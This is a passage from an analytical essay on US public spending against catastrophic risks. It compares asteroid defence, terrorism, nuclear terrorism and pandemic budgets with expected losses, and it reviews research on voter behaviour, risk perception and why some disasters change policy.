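The meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk on 15 February 2013 did not cause the 2014 request, because the White House had already settled on the $40 million by then. The meteor was only 18 metres wide, but it released as much energy as 30 atomic bombs and injured more than 1,000 people, many of them through broken glass. It may still have made Congress more willing to agree to the request.

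The third increase paid for a spacecraft called DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test. Congress began funding it in fiscal 2017 and 2018, before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier attributes the early funding to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which was to manage DART. The laboratory was finishing a probe to study the Sun and had no planetary mission to follow it.

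Dreier has better evidence that the astronaut plans influenced the funding than that the laboratory did. NASA cited the plans in both budget requests, while Dreier infers the laboratory's influence from the timing and from the fact that Congress gave more than the president had asked for. Neither explanation means that the money was badly spent.

### The DART test

NASA's DART mission tested the simplest way to deflect an asteroid, by crashing a spacecraft into it. NASA chose Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that circles a larger one, because astronomers could measure the effect by timing its orbit. The spacecraft hit Dimorphos in September 2022. The impact changed its orbital period by 33 minutes and its speed by 2.6 millimetres per second, according to *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025).

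A push this small works only if it comes early. An asteroid travelling alone that changed speed by the same amount would drift about 80 kilometres a year from where it would otherwise have been. The drift could be a few times larger, because the push also changes how long the asteroid takes to orbit the Sun. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so one push of this strength might have to come decades before the impact. A heavier spacecraft, or several spacecraft, could act later.

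DART made early detection more valuable, because a warning is worth much more if someone can act on it. But it was only one test on one asteroid, and NASA has not tried the other methods it has studied, which include nuclear explosions and using a spacecraft's gravity to pull an asteroid slowly aside.

### The NEO Surveyor telescope

Ground-based telescopes have trouble finding dark asteroids and those that approach from the direction of the Sun. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope, will detect these asteroids by their heat, which also allows a better estimate of their size. NASA requires it to find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids wider than 140 metres within five years. Together with ground-based telescopes, it is meant to reach 90% in about twelve years.

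The NEO Surveyor telescope had money problems from the start. Congress provided $142 million for fiscal 2022, but NASA did not let the project use most of it, according to *ASD Funding for NEO Surveyor*, a paper from the Alliance for Space Development, an advocacy group. The Planetary Society's *A joint-letter in support of NEO Surveyor* asked Congress to add at least $130 million to bring the project's funding up to $170 million. The shortage forced NASA to draw up a new plan in 2022. To save money in the short term, NASA delayed the launch from 2026 to no later than June 2028, which raised the telescope's estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

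The project has kept to the new plan. It could launch as early as September 2027, and NASA (2026) announced in October 2026 that the spacecraft's sunshade was ready. The office that oversees planetary defence has fewer resources. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that in May 2025 it had one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor.

### The alarm of 2025 and the budgets that followed

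At the end of 2024 astronomers discovered an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide, called 2024 YR4, that had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated chance passed 1% in January and reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025, before new observations reduced it to almost nothing within days. For the first time, NASA used its formal procedure for warning other agencies and governments, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025).

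It is normal for the estimated probability of an impact to rise and then suddenly fall. Early observations leave a wide band of places where the asteroid might be on the critical day, with the Earth somewhere inside it. As astronomers narrow the band, the Earth takes up a larger share of it and the probability rises, then falls once the band no longer includes the Earth. This makes decisions hard, because a government may have to launch a deflection mission while an impact is still unlikely. Rusty Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut, says in David's *NASA or the Space Force* that the chance might be only one in five or one in twenty at that point.

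During the alarm, Jared Isaacman, who later became NASA's administrator, wrote that planetary defence seemed "disproportionately underfunded". In a 2023 Pew Research Center poll, 60% of Americans had already said that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 12% for sending people to the Moon.

For fiscal 2026 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47%, but it requested slightly more for planetary defence than NASA had in 2024. The alarm probably had little to do with this, because the same request would have ended a mission to Apophis, an asteroid over 300 metres wide that will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029. The White House more likely spared NEO Surveyor because it was nearly finished. Congress rejected most of the cuts in January 2026. It gave NEO Surveyor $300 million, more than the $266 million requested,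 and kept the Apophis mission with $20 million, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026).

For fiscal 2027, the White House again tried to cut NASA's science budget, this time proposing a 46% reduction. The request still funded NEO Surveyor and two other science missions close to launch (Dreier, 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). The House Appropriations Committee and a Senate subcommittee both rejected a cut that large. The House committee recommended $6 billion for science and the Senate subcommittee $7.43 billion, compared with $3.9 billion in the request (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*).

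### Whether NEO Surveyor is worth its cost

The table shows how many deaths per year, worldwide, NEO Surveyor would have to prevent to break even. The calculation spreads the $1.6 billion cost over a hundred years because the mission's catalogue should stay useful for about that long. It is done twice, once with the American health department's value for each death prevented and once with the global average that Glennerster's team used.

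| Deaths that count, and the value of each | Discount rate of 2% | Discount rate of 7% |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths, $14.1 million | 3 | 8 |
| All deaths, $1.3 million | 29 | 86 |
| American deaths only, $14.1 million | 66 | 199 |

The council's estimate of 91 deaths a year is now too high, because astronomers have found many more asteroids since 2010. If the risk from large objects has halved and the risk from smaller ones has fallen by a third, about 50 deaths a year remain. If NEO Surveyor removes half of that remaining risk, or 25 deaths a year, it passes easily when every death is valued at the American figure. It falls just short at the global value with a 2% discount rate, and it fails the other three tests.

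The 25 is a rough guess. It may be too high, because it assumes that every warning leads to a successful deflection or evacuation, and because the new Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile will find some of the same objects. But the calculation leaves out property damage, and some estimates of the loss are much larger. Insurance Journal (2017) cited Judge Richard Posner's estimate of $12 billion a year, about nine times the value of 91 deaths at $14.1 million each. That estimate is probably too high now, because astronomers have since catalogued more of the large asteroids.

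Finishing the telescope is easier to justify than starting it. In its 2026 request, NASA expected NEO Surveyor to need about $410 million from fiscal 2027 to 2030, roughly a quarter of the full cost. Counting only that spending lowers every threshold in the table by about three-quarters, so 25 deaths a year would be enough to pass every test except the one that counts only American deaths at 7%.

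### Asteroids compared with larger risks

Critics can fairly ask why asteroid defense gets so much money. The $297 million for fiscal 2024 comes to over $3 million for each of the 91 deaths a year the council expected. At that rate, governments would spend more than $700 billion a year on pandemics, even using the lowest estimate of 240,000 deaths a year. In 2010 the council also listed 36,000 deaths a year from earthquakes and 1.2 million from traffic accidents.

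This imbalance is partly a result of the first search's success. Before that search, NASA spent less than $4,000 a year per expected death, and the ratio rose partly because the search removed most of the expected deaths from the calculation. Spending per expected death is also the wrong test, because it does not measure the benefit of spending more.

Marginal benefit does not favour asteroids either. The first search cost about $55,000 for each death it removed from the estimated yearly toll, whereas the NEO Surveyor telescope would cost about $64 million, over a thousand times as much. At the global value of a life and the 4% discount rate that Glennerster's team used, the telescope returns about 50 cents per dollar of its full cost, while even the last and least productive part of their vaccine programme returns nearly $4.

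Some people would give extra weight to preventing human extinction. Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* builds on an earlier estimate that Jason Matheny made as part of a study of how to reduce that risk. The risk of extinction was a strong argument for the first search, but it is a weaker one for NEO Surveyor, because the asteroids that could threaten everyone are the largest and easiest to see, and astronomers have already found most of them.

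The critics are therefore right that an extra dollar would do more good in vaccine factories than in asteroid defence. But this is mainly a reason to spend more on pandemics, because moving money from asteroids would add little. NASA's planetary defence budget in 2024 was $297 million, less than half of one percent of the $65.3 billion pandemic plan that Congress declined to fund. NASA expected that budget to fall to $81 million in fiscal 2028, once it had built the telescope.

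## The four budgets side by side

Dividing one year of US spending on each threat by the expected loss from that threat puts the four cases on one scale. A result of $2 means the government spends two dollars for every dollar of harm it should expect. Spending and losses in the table are in billions of dollars, at the prices each source used.

| Threat and whose losses count | US spending per year | Expected deaths per year | Expected loss per year | Spending per dollar of expected loss |
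|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, US | 70.5 | 11 to 300 | 0.15 to 20 | $3.50 to $465 |
| Nuclear terrorism, US | 0.45 | 0.03 to 2,000 | 0.0006 to 34 | $0.01 to $790 |
| Pandemics, US | 0.95 to 10 | 2,500 to 26,000 | 35 to 367 | $0.003 to $0.28 |
| Asteroids, US | 0.34 | 1 to 33 | 0.02 to 0.46 | $0.74 to $17 |
| Nuclear terrorism, worldwide | 0.45 | 0.03 to 2,000 | 0.002 to 136 | $0.003 to $195 |
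| Pandemics, worldwide | 0.95 to 10 | 240,000 to 2.5 million | 427 to 3,300 | $0.0003 to $0.02 |
| Asteroids, worldwide | 0.34 | 36 to 813 | 0.05 to 1.1 | $0.32 to $7.30 |

Terrorism has no worldwide row because homeland security money protects the United States. The worldwide rows for the other threats leave out what other governments spend.

### Where the figures come from

The $70.5 billion is the homeland security total for fiscal 2017, the last year OMB counted. It is probably the amount requested. The nuclear figure is the 2026 appropriation for guarding and removing bomb material, converting reactors and catching smugglers. For asteroids, a congressional bill for fiscal 2026 provided $341 million, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU 2025). That included the $300 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope, an amount that later became law.

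Pandemic preparedness has no single budget. The two main grants to states and hospitals came to about $0.95 billion in fiscal 2020, but that total leaves out vaccine development and stockpiles. The $10 billion figure is an assumption, set slightly above the highest yearly cost of the 2021 White House plan that Congress declined to fund.

The low figure for terrorism is the average number of people terrorists killed each year in the United States from 2002 to 2017, and it excludes property damage. The high figure assumes an attack like the one in September 2001 every ten years. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* puts an American's yearly odds of dying in a terrorist attack between 1970 and 2015 at 1 in 4 million. At today's population, that would be about 85 deaths a year, which is well within the range.

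For nuclear terrorism, the low figures use Mueller's twenty hurdles, with even odds of clearing each, and the high figures use Bunn's estimate of 3.4% a year. The American row assumes that any bomb would explode in the United States and do $1 trillion of damage there, while the worldwide row uses Bunn's $4 trillion. The asteroid range, which GiveWell cites, is for the risk left after the first search.

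The American pandemic row needs the most arithmetic. Fan and colleagues' estimate implies that about 7,500 of the 720,000 people killed in an average year would be American, or 1.04%. The row applies that share to the lowest and highest worldwide tolls and values each American death at $14.1 million:

low loss = 240,000 × 1.04% × $14.1 million = $35.2 billion

high loss = 2.5 million × 1.04% × $14.1 million = $367 billion

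highest ratio = $10 billion ÷ $35.2 billion = $0.28

lowest ratio = $0.95 billion ÷ $367 billion = $0.003

Covid gives a rough check. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that it cost the United States $16 trillion, and they put the yearly chance of a pandemic that bad at about 1%. The expected loss would then be $160 billion a year, near the middle of the range.

### Which rankings survive the uncertainty

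Pandemics get less money than terrorism, relative to expected loss, at every point in these ranges. Even with the highest loss for terrorism, and the lowest loss and generous $10 billion budget for pandemics, terrorism gets about twelve times as much per dollar of expected loss. Terrorism would have to cause losses of about $250 billion a year to close that gap, which is more than if the September 2001 attacks happened every year.

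Where nuclear security ranks depends almost entirely on the probability of an attack. If the chance of a $1 trillion attack is below about 1 in 800 per decade, nuclear security gets more per dollar of expected American loss than homeland security does, even on homeland security's most favourable estimate. At 1% per decade it gets 45 cents, which puts it between terrorism and pandemics. Above about 1.6% it gets less than 28 cents, the top of the pandemic range. Specialists' views of the probability fall on both sides of these thresholds, so nuclear security's rank cannot be determined from the table.

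Asteroids look generously funded compared with pandemics. NASA spends between $420,000 and $9.5 million for each death expected worldwide, while American pandemic spending is at most about $42,000 per expected death. But homeland security costs at least $235 million for each American death expected from terrorism, and the asteroid budget exceeds that figure only at the very bottom of the range for asteroid deaths. If losses are measured in dollars instead of deaths, the ranges for asteroids and terrorism overlap, because an attack like the one in 2001 does so much economic damage.

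The asteroid figure also depends on the year. Most of the $341 million is for building one telescope. The programme that pays for the search itself had a budget of $41 million in fiscal 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. Using that figure instead would lower every asteroid ratio by about seven-eighths.

### Three changes of assumption

The next table shows dollars of spending per dollar of expected loss, starting from one loss estimate for each threat. To test the claim that pandemics are neglected under unfavorable assumptions, it uses the highest loss estimate for terrorism, the lowest for pandemics and the $10 billion pandemic budget. It also assumes a 1% chance of a nuclear attack per decade and 91 asteroid deaths a year.

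| Assumption | Terrorism | Nuclear terrorism | Pandemics | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses worldwide | 3.50 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.90 |
| US losses only | 3.50 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 6.60 |
| US losses, with the worst events added | 0.37 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 6.60 |
| US losses, with wars counted as spending | 8.70 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 6.60 |
| US losses, with wars counted as losses | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 6.60 |

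Counting only domestic deaths makes every budget except homeland security look more generous. It raises the pandemic ratio about twelvefold and roughly doubles the asteroid ratio, but pandemics still have the lowest ratio. The effect would be larger if the worldwide rows for pandemics and asteroids valued each life at $14.1 million instead of $1.3 million.

Including the worst events makes a bigger difference. The third row adds a $5 trillion nuclear explosion in New York, at Bunn's probability, to the losses from terrorism. It also adds Ord's estimate of the risk that an engineered pandemic kills everyone to the losses from pandemics. The asteroid figure stays the same because it already includes the largest impacts. The terrorism figure falls from $3.50 to 37 cents, and the figures for nuclear security and pandemics both fall below one cent. If Ord's probability is a hundred times too high,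 the pandemic figure falls only to about 20 cents.

Some published estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism are higher than Bunn's. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison put the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States within ten years at about 50%, while others put it at around 5%, according to Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), an economics paper on choosing between disasters. Allison's figure would bring terrorism down to 19 cents, below the 28 cents for pandemics when their worst case is left out. But the ten years passed without an attack, and it would be inconsistent to include the worst case for terrorism but not for pandemics.

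Mueller and Stewart point out that an analyst can treat the wars after 2001 as a cost of counterterrorism or as part of the loss from the attacks. This choice changes the ratio 25-fold. Counting the wars as spending raises the 2017 total to $174.7 billion and the ratio to $8.70. Counting them as losses raises the cost of another such attack to about $2 trillion and lowers the ratio to 35 cents.

The most secure result in the comparison is that pandemics are underfunded relative to terrorism, though the size of the gap is very uncertain. The 28 cents for pandemics is close enough to the 35 or 37 cents for terrorism that adjusting for inflation could erase the difference, but it comes from pairing the lowest pandemic loss with a budget that is probably too high. Using the $0.95 billion in grants as the budget instead would give 3 cents.

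### Why a high ratio does not prove waste

A threat can look small because earlier spending worked, as it did with the first asteroid search. But better science also lowered the estimate of asteroid deaths. According to GiveWell's sources, the estimate fell from about 3,000 deaths a year to about 1,000 because astronomers reduced their count of large asteroids and raised the size they thought necessary for a global disaster. The rest of the fall, below 1,000, was due to the search.

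The low figure for terrorism, 11 deaths a year, comes from a period when the new security was already in place. The high figure is an estimate of deaths without the new measures, so it is a fairer basis for judging the whole programme.

Neither figure shows what the next dollar would achieve. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centres in which asking people to report suspicious packages, one of the cheapest measures, reduced the risk of an attack by 60%. Searching bags at the entrances, which was costly and inconvenient, reduced it by 15%.

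Many programmes also have more than one purpose. Border officers intercept drugs as well as terrorists, and public health laboratories test for ordinary diseases between pandemics. Charging the whole cost to one threat overstates spending on that threat. A budget may also leave out relevant work. The mission to study the asteroid Apophis is outside NASA's planetary defence budget, although the NASA Office of Inspector General expects its results to help planetary defence. The national strategy on asteroids gives roles to 17 federal departments, agencies and offices, but the $341 million covers only NASA.

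A low ratio can help a government decide where to look for measures that would return more than they cost, as vaccine factories probably would. It does not prove that the government should spend more.

### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

Cost-benefit analysis normally treats each programme separately and approves it if the benefits exceed the costs. Martin and Pindyck show that this can give the wrong answer when the programmes are large enough to affect a society's standard of living. Paying to avert one catastrophe leaves people poorer now, so further spending hurts them more. It also leaves people richer in the future, so preventing a second loss is worth less to them.

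In their example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date. Each would halve what people can consume, and the two together would leave them with a quarter. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. Welfare is measured so that a given loss hurts more when people are poor:

welfare = −(1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later)

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
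|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The best choice is the one closest to zero, which is to avert one catastrophe and accept the other. Each programme would pass if assessed alone, because people would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to avert either catastrophe and the cost is only 35%. But they would give up only 60% to avert both. Once they have committed 40% to the first, the extra 20% is a third of the 60% they have left. This is less than the 35% cost, so the second programme fails.

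The interaction can also make a programme more valuable. People would give up 33% to avert one of the catastrophes if it were the only threat, but 40% if the other threatened them too, because they would then expect to be poorer and a further fall would hurt them more.

For two catastrophes, the general rule is that society should avert the second only if:

B₂ ÷ K₂ > 1 + B₁

B is the benefit of averting a catastrophe and K is the cost, both as proportional changes in welfare. In the example, B is 0.67 and K is 0.54 for each catastrophe. The second programme's ratio of B to K is 1.24, but it would need to be 1.67 for the programme to be worth funding. With more than two catastrophes, choosing the best programme first and then the next best can give the wrong answer, so an analyst has to compare every combination.

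Martin and Pindyck tried this with seven threats, using rough guesses for many of the inputs. They assumed a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 3.5% of people, and a 4% yearly chance of nuclear terrorism. Although all seven programmes passed a separate test, the best plan left out earthquakes and climate change. When they assumed people were more averse to risk, the best plan included climate change but left out earthquakes, storms and bioterrorism. Both plans covered pandemics and nuclear terrorism. Martin and Pindyck did not include asteroids, which they considered much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

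The result matters less for the four American budgets, which together come to less than half of one percent of the economy and remove only part of each risk. Averting pandemics completely would raise the benefit needed to justify the next programme by 19% under the milder assumption about risk aversion, and would triple it under the stronger one. The vaccine factories that Glennerster and colleagues study would prevent about 6% of the harm from the next serious pandemic. A programme that removed 6% of the risk would raise the required benefit by about 1% under the milder assumption or 12% under the stronger one, which is small compared with a twelvefold gap between budgets.

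## What disasters do to voters and public attention

The United States budgets at least twelve times as much for terrorism as for pandemics, relative to the expected loss from each. One explanation is that politicians spend on what voters notice and fear, and that voters notice most disasters only after they happen. The evidence supports part of this explanation, but not the common claim that voters don't want prevention.

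### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

That claim comes largely from one paper, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). It compares federal disaster spending in about 3,100 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and planning for earthquakes. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 dollars. Natural disasters did $16.5 billion of damage a year.

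Healy and Malhotra looked at changes within each county, so that lasting differences between places, such as a coastal county that always votes Republican and often has hurricanes, would not affect the results. They also adjusted for nationwide swings from one election to the next. The president's party did better where relief spending had risen. An increase from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election raised the party's vote share by about 0.77 of a percentage point, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

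However, relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it went to local governments for work such as clearing debris. Voters may therefore be responding to who receives the money rather than to whether it is spent before or after a disaster. It is not possible to tell from the data, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

The paper is also the source of a widely quoted estimate that a dollar of preparedness saves about fifteen dollars of later damage. When preparedness spending in a county rose by 1% over two election cycles, damage in the next cycle fell by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle and preparedness spending came to $670 million over two cycles, so:

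damage prevented = 0.105% × $47 billion = $49.4 million

extra spending = 1% × $670 million = $6.7 million

return in one cycle = $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million = $7.37

Flood defences last longer than one four-year cycle. Healy and Malhotra assumed a 4% interest rate and a 6% yearly loss of effectiveness, which makes each cycle's benefit worth about two-thirds of the one before. The benefits over all cycles total about $15.

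The $15 estimate is very uncertain, as the paper's standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average, and the next project would probably return less. The estimate covers damage to property and crops from fairly common disasters, so we can infer little from it about the return on preparing for a pandemic. Other estimates for ordinary disasters are similar, including a US Chamber of Commerce figure of $13 cited in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

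### Whether voters dislike prevention

Later work in France found the same voting pattern. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (2024) reports that prevention plans protected local budgets from the cost of disasters but won incumbents no votes.

Election results do not show what voters want, though, because people cannot reward a policy they have never heard of. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. Before the survey mentioned either idea, 30% brought up prevention and 33% brought up relief. When asked to choose between the two, 69% put prevention first and 20% put relief first. A smaller survey in 2023, when Covid was less prominent, also found that most people put prevention first.

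Respondents also judged imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster policy. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. This is nearly the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found, but respondents in the experiment knew what each governor had done, which real voters seldom do.

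To check whether people meant what they said, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures on disaster preparedness. Voters passed nine of the eleven (82%) that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. The difference amounts to about one measure. Both papers cite the same measure, a $4.1 billion flood-protection bond that Californians approved in 2006. Gilens and colleagues count it as evidence of real support for prevention. Healy and Malhotra point out that experts had long warned about the state's levees, and that large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005.

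*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) helps to reconcile the two results. It reports an experiment in southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year. Respondents chose between invented candidates whose records on floods were randomly varied. Efforts at relief won more support than efforts at prevention, but when respondents learned that a policy had worked, they valued successful prevention about as much as successful relief. They seem to have preferred relief because they doubted that prevention would work.

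Most plausibly, voters like prevention but rarely see it, and cannot see the disasters it averts. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's brief on a 2022 study, reports that American legislators tend to assume, wrongly, that the public cares more about relief than preparedness. Voters may also fail to punish poor preparation. *How COVID-19 affects voting for incumbents* (2024) found that in the French local elections of 2020, incumbents of both left and right gained votes in the areas where Covid had killed the most people.

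Visibility also helps explain why counterterrorism is an exception. Healy and Malhotra note that airport security is a form of preparedness that travellers see every time they fly. Few people see a public health laboratory or an idle vaccine factory.

### Fear that ignores the odds

A second explanation comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), who argued in *Probability Neglect* that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little weight to how likely it is. People may also make the opposite error and treat a risk that is not on their minds as if it did not exist. After an earthquake, for example, more households buy earthquake insurance, but the number falls as memories fade.

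*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes a 2001 experiment that asked participants how much they would pay to avoid an imaginary electric shock, painful but not dangerous. The typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should pay only about ten cents to avoid a 1% chance of it. When the threat was a $20 fine, participants would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as to avoid a 1% chance.

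Sunstein and Zeckhauser then asked Harvard law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. The table shows the average answers.

| Risk removed | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
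| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |

With the gruesome description, a tenfold difference in risk hardly changed the answers. They work out to $25 million per death prevented for the larger risk and $211 million for the smaller one. Federal agencies value preventing a death at about $14 million.

These experiments are weak evidence. The payments were imaginary, and most of the arsenic groups had fewer than twenty people. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, failed to reproduce the result of another experiment in the 2001 shock paper, in which participants chose between cash and a kiss from a film star. Even the students who read the plain description would pay only four times as much to remove ten times the risk. People clearly respond too little to differences between small probabilities, but it is less certain how much of this is due to emotion.

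Probability neglect can explain why the public accepts very expensive protection against unlikely attacks, but it cannot by itself explain the pattern of spending. If people responded only to how bad an outcome would be, nuclear bombs and severe pandemics would get most of the money. Only about a tenth of homeland security funds went to defence against catastrophic threats, so something else must determine which terrible outcome people have in mind.

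### Why attacks frighten people more than disease

From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. Slovic summarised the results in *Perception of Risk* (1987). People most dreaded hazards that they could not control, that could kill many at once, and whose risks fell unfairly on some people while others benefited. They also worried about new and invisible hazards. The more they dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths much more closely than the public's did. Slovic's group later described these as two ways of judging danger, "risk as feelings" and "risk as analysis", in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*.

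Terrorist attacks are sudden, uncontrollable, deadly and deliberate. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), also by Sunstein and Zeckhauser, argues that people react more strongly to risks that others impose on them because such risks make them indignant as well as afraid. The best evidence is a study that compared radiation from nuclear waste with radiation from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. People felt more threatened by the waste even when the risks were identical. This outrage had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. In another study, people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against death from any cause, including terrorism.

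Such fear can be deadly. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that 2,300 more Americans died on the roads by the end of 2003 because slow airport checks and fear of flying had led people to drive.

A lack of dread explains the neglect of seasonal influenza better than it explains the neglect of pandemics after 2020. Influenza is familiar, has no culprit, and kills people one at a time in different places. But Covid was new, invisible and hard to control, and in the spring of 2020 it frightened people enough to empty city streets. It is still unclear why that fear did not last, or did not become support for preparation.

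### When a disaster changes policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland tried to explain why some disasters lead to new laws and others do not. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm later. The damage falls mainly on one place or group, and officials learn of the event at the same time as the public. Officials therefore have little chance to control how it is presented, and groups that lost earlier arguments can reopen them.

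Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes gave engineers and seismologists a chance to press Congress for safer buildings and more research. Hurricanes had no comparable group of professional advocates, and Congress talked mostly about relief. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and television showed birds covered in oil. The public could blame the captain and the company. Oil spill bills had been stuck in Congress for over a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

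The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) that blame matters because it leads people to see a disaster as a failure that someone can correct, rather than as bad luck. People rarely demand a new law against an act of nature, but they may demand one against negligence or malice.

Most disasters change little. Healy and Malhotra found that damage in a county did not predict how much the government later spent there on preparedness. Even after great disasters, public attention fades quickly. In late 2006, about a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as the top concern. After Hurricane Betsy struck the city in 1965, the government began levee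 work that it planned to complete by 1978, but the work was still unfinished when Katrina hit.

### September 2001 and Covid

Within ten weeks of the September 2001 attacks, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration to screen air passengers. It added the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 and a single director's post to oversee the intelligence agencies in 2004. All three still exist. Covid killed more than a million Americans, and on many days in January 2021 it killed more Americans than the attacks had. Congress spent trillions on relief, but the main new federal institution for preparedness was a small White House office, which had lost almost all its staff by mid-2025.

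Birkland's conditions explain part of the difference. The victims of 2001 died in one morning, in a few places, on live television, while Covid's victims died over several years, often in hospitals and nursing homes that kept visitors out. The bereaved families of 2001 became an effective lobby that helped to force an independent commission on the White House and then campaigned for its recommendations. Covid families also organised, and senators put a similar commission into an early version of the PREVENT Pandemics Act, but Congress removed it before passing the law.

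Having a proposal ready explains less of the difference between the two cases, because both had one. A national commission recommended a homeland security agency in early 2001, so members of Congress already had a plan when the attacks came. Pandemic specialists had plans too, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense had been publishing recommendations since 2015. Its chairmen had experience turning a disaster into an institution. Joe Lieberman had sponsored a Senate bill for a homeland security department, and Tom Ridge had been the first person to run the department. Even so, Congress did not create a comparable institution after the pandemic.

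Blame is probably the more important difference. Almost every American agreed that al-Qaeda was responsible for the attacks, and both parties could respond by strengthening the agencies that had failed to stop them. After Covid, Americans variously blamed President Trump, the Chinese government, state governors and the public health authorities. Those authorities had closed schools and businesses, and many people concluded that they should have less power. About half of the states passed laws to limit these authorities' emergency powers.

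Even so, Gilens and colleagues found that majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government thought the government should have spent more beforehand to prepare for a pandemic like Covid. Political division made it harder for leaders to act on that agreement.

The two disasters differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot prove which difference mattered. Covid also led to more lasting changes elsewhere than in the United States. In 2021 the European Union set up a health emergency authority and Britain created the UK Health Security Agency, and in 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement. A theory about how people in general respond to disease would not easily explain why the United States did less.

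### Whether officials follow public fear or create it

All these explanations assume that the public becomes alarmed first and officials respond. Mueller and Stewart describe several occasions when officials spread alarm on thin evidence. In 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft announced that al-Qaeda intended to attack within months and that its arrangements were 90% complete, but no such attack came. The journalist James Fallows, whom they quote, explained the incentive. If officials support more security and nothing happens, the measures seem to have worked, but if they oppose it, they will be blamed for any later attack.

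Mueller and Stewart think politicians exaggerate the electoral danger of restraint. Ronald Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 of them in 1983, and won re-election easily the next year. In 2007 Michael Bloomberg, the mayor of New York, told people worried about terrorism to "get a life", and he later won another term. These cases show that leaders have some freedom to act with restraint, but neither involved an attack on the scale of September 2001. Officials probably prolonged the fear that the 2001 attacks created. As Mueller and Stewart also point out, people who demand that officials "do something" do not specify how much to spend or on what, so public demand cannot fully explain a budget of $70 billion.

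### Whether the public is entitled to its fears

People may reasonably care more about murder than about accidents or disease that kill as many people. A government that cannot protect its citizens from deliberate attack fails at a basic duty. Reassurance also has some value of its own. Sunstein and Zeckhauser compare airport screening to mounted police, who may catch fewer criminals than officers in cars but make people feel safer.

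The study for the Department of Homeland Security, however, only doubled the value of preventing a death from terrorism. To explain the gap between terrorism and pandemic budgets, people would have to give harm from terrorism at least twelve times as much weight as harm from disease.

The 2017 homeland security budget came to about $217 per American. Without that spending, if an attack like the one in 2001 happened every ten years, each person's yearly risk of dying in one would be a little under one in a million. The Harvard students said they would pay an average of $211 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of a gruesome cancer. The match is a coincidence, but a budget of this size is not far from what frightened people say they would pay.

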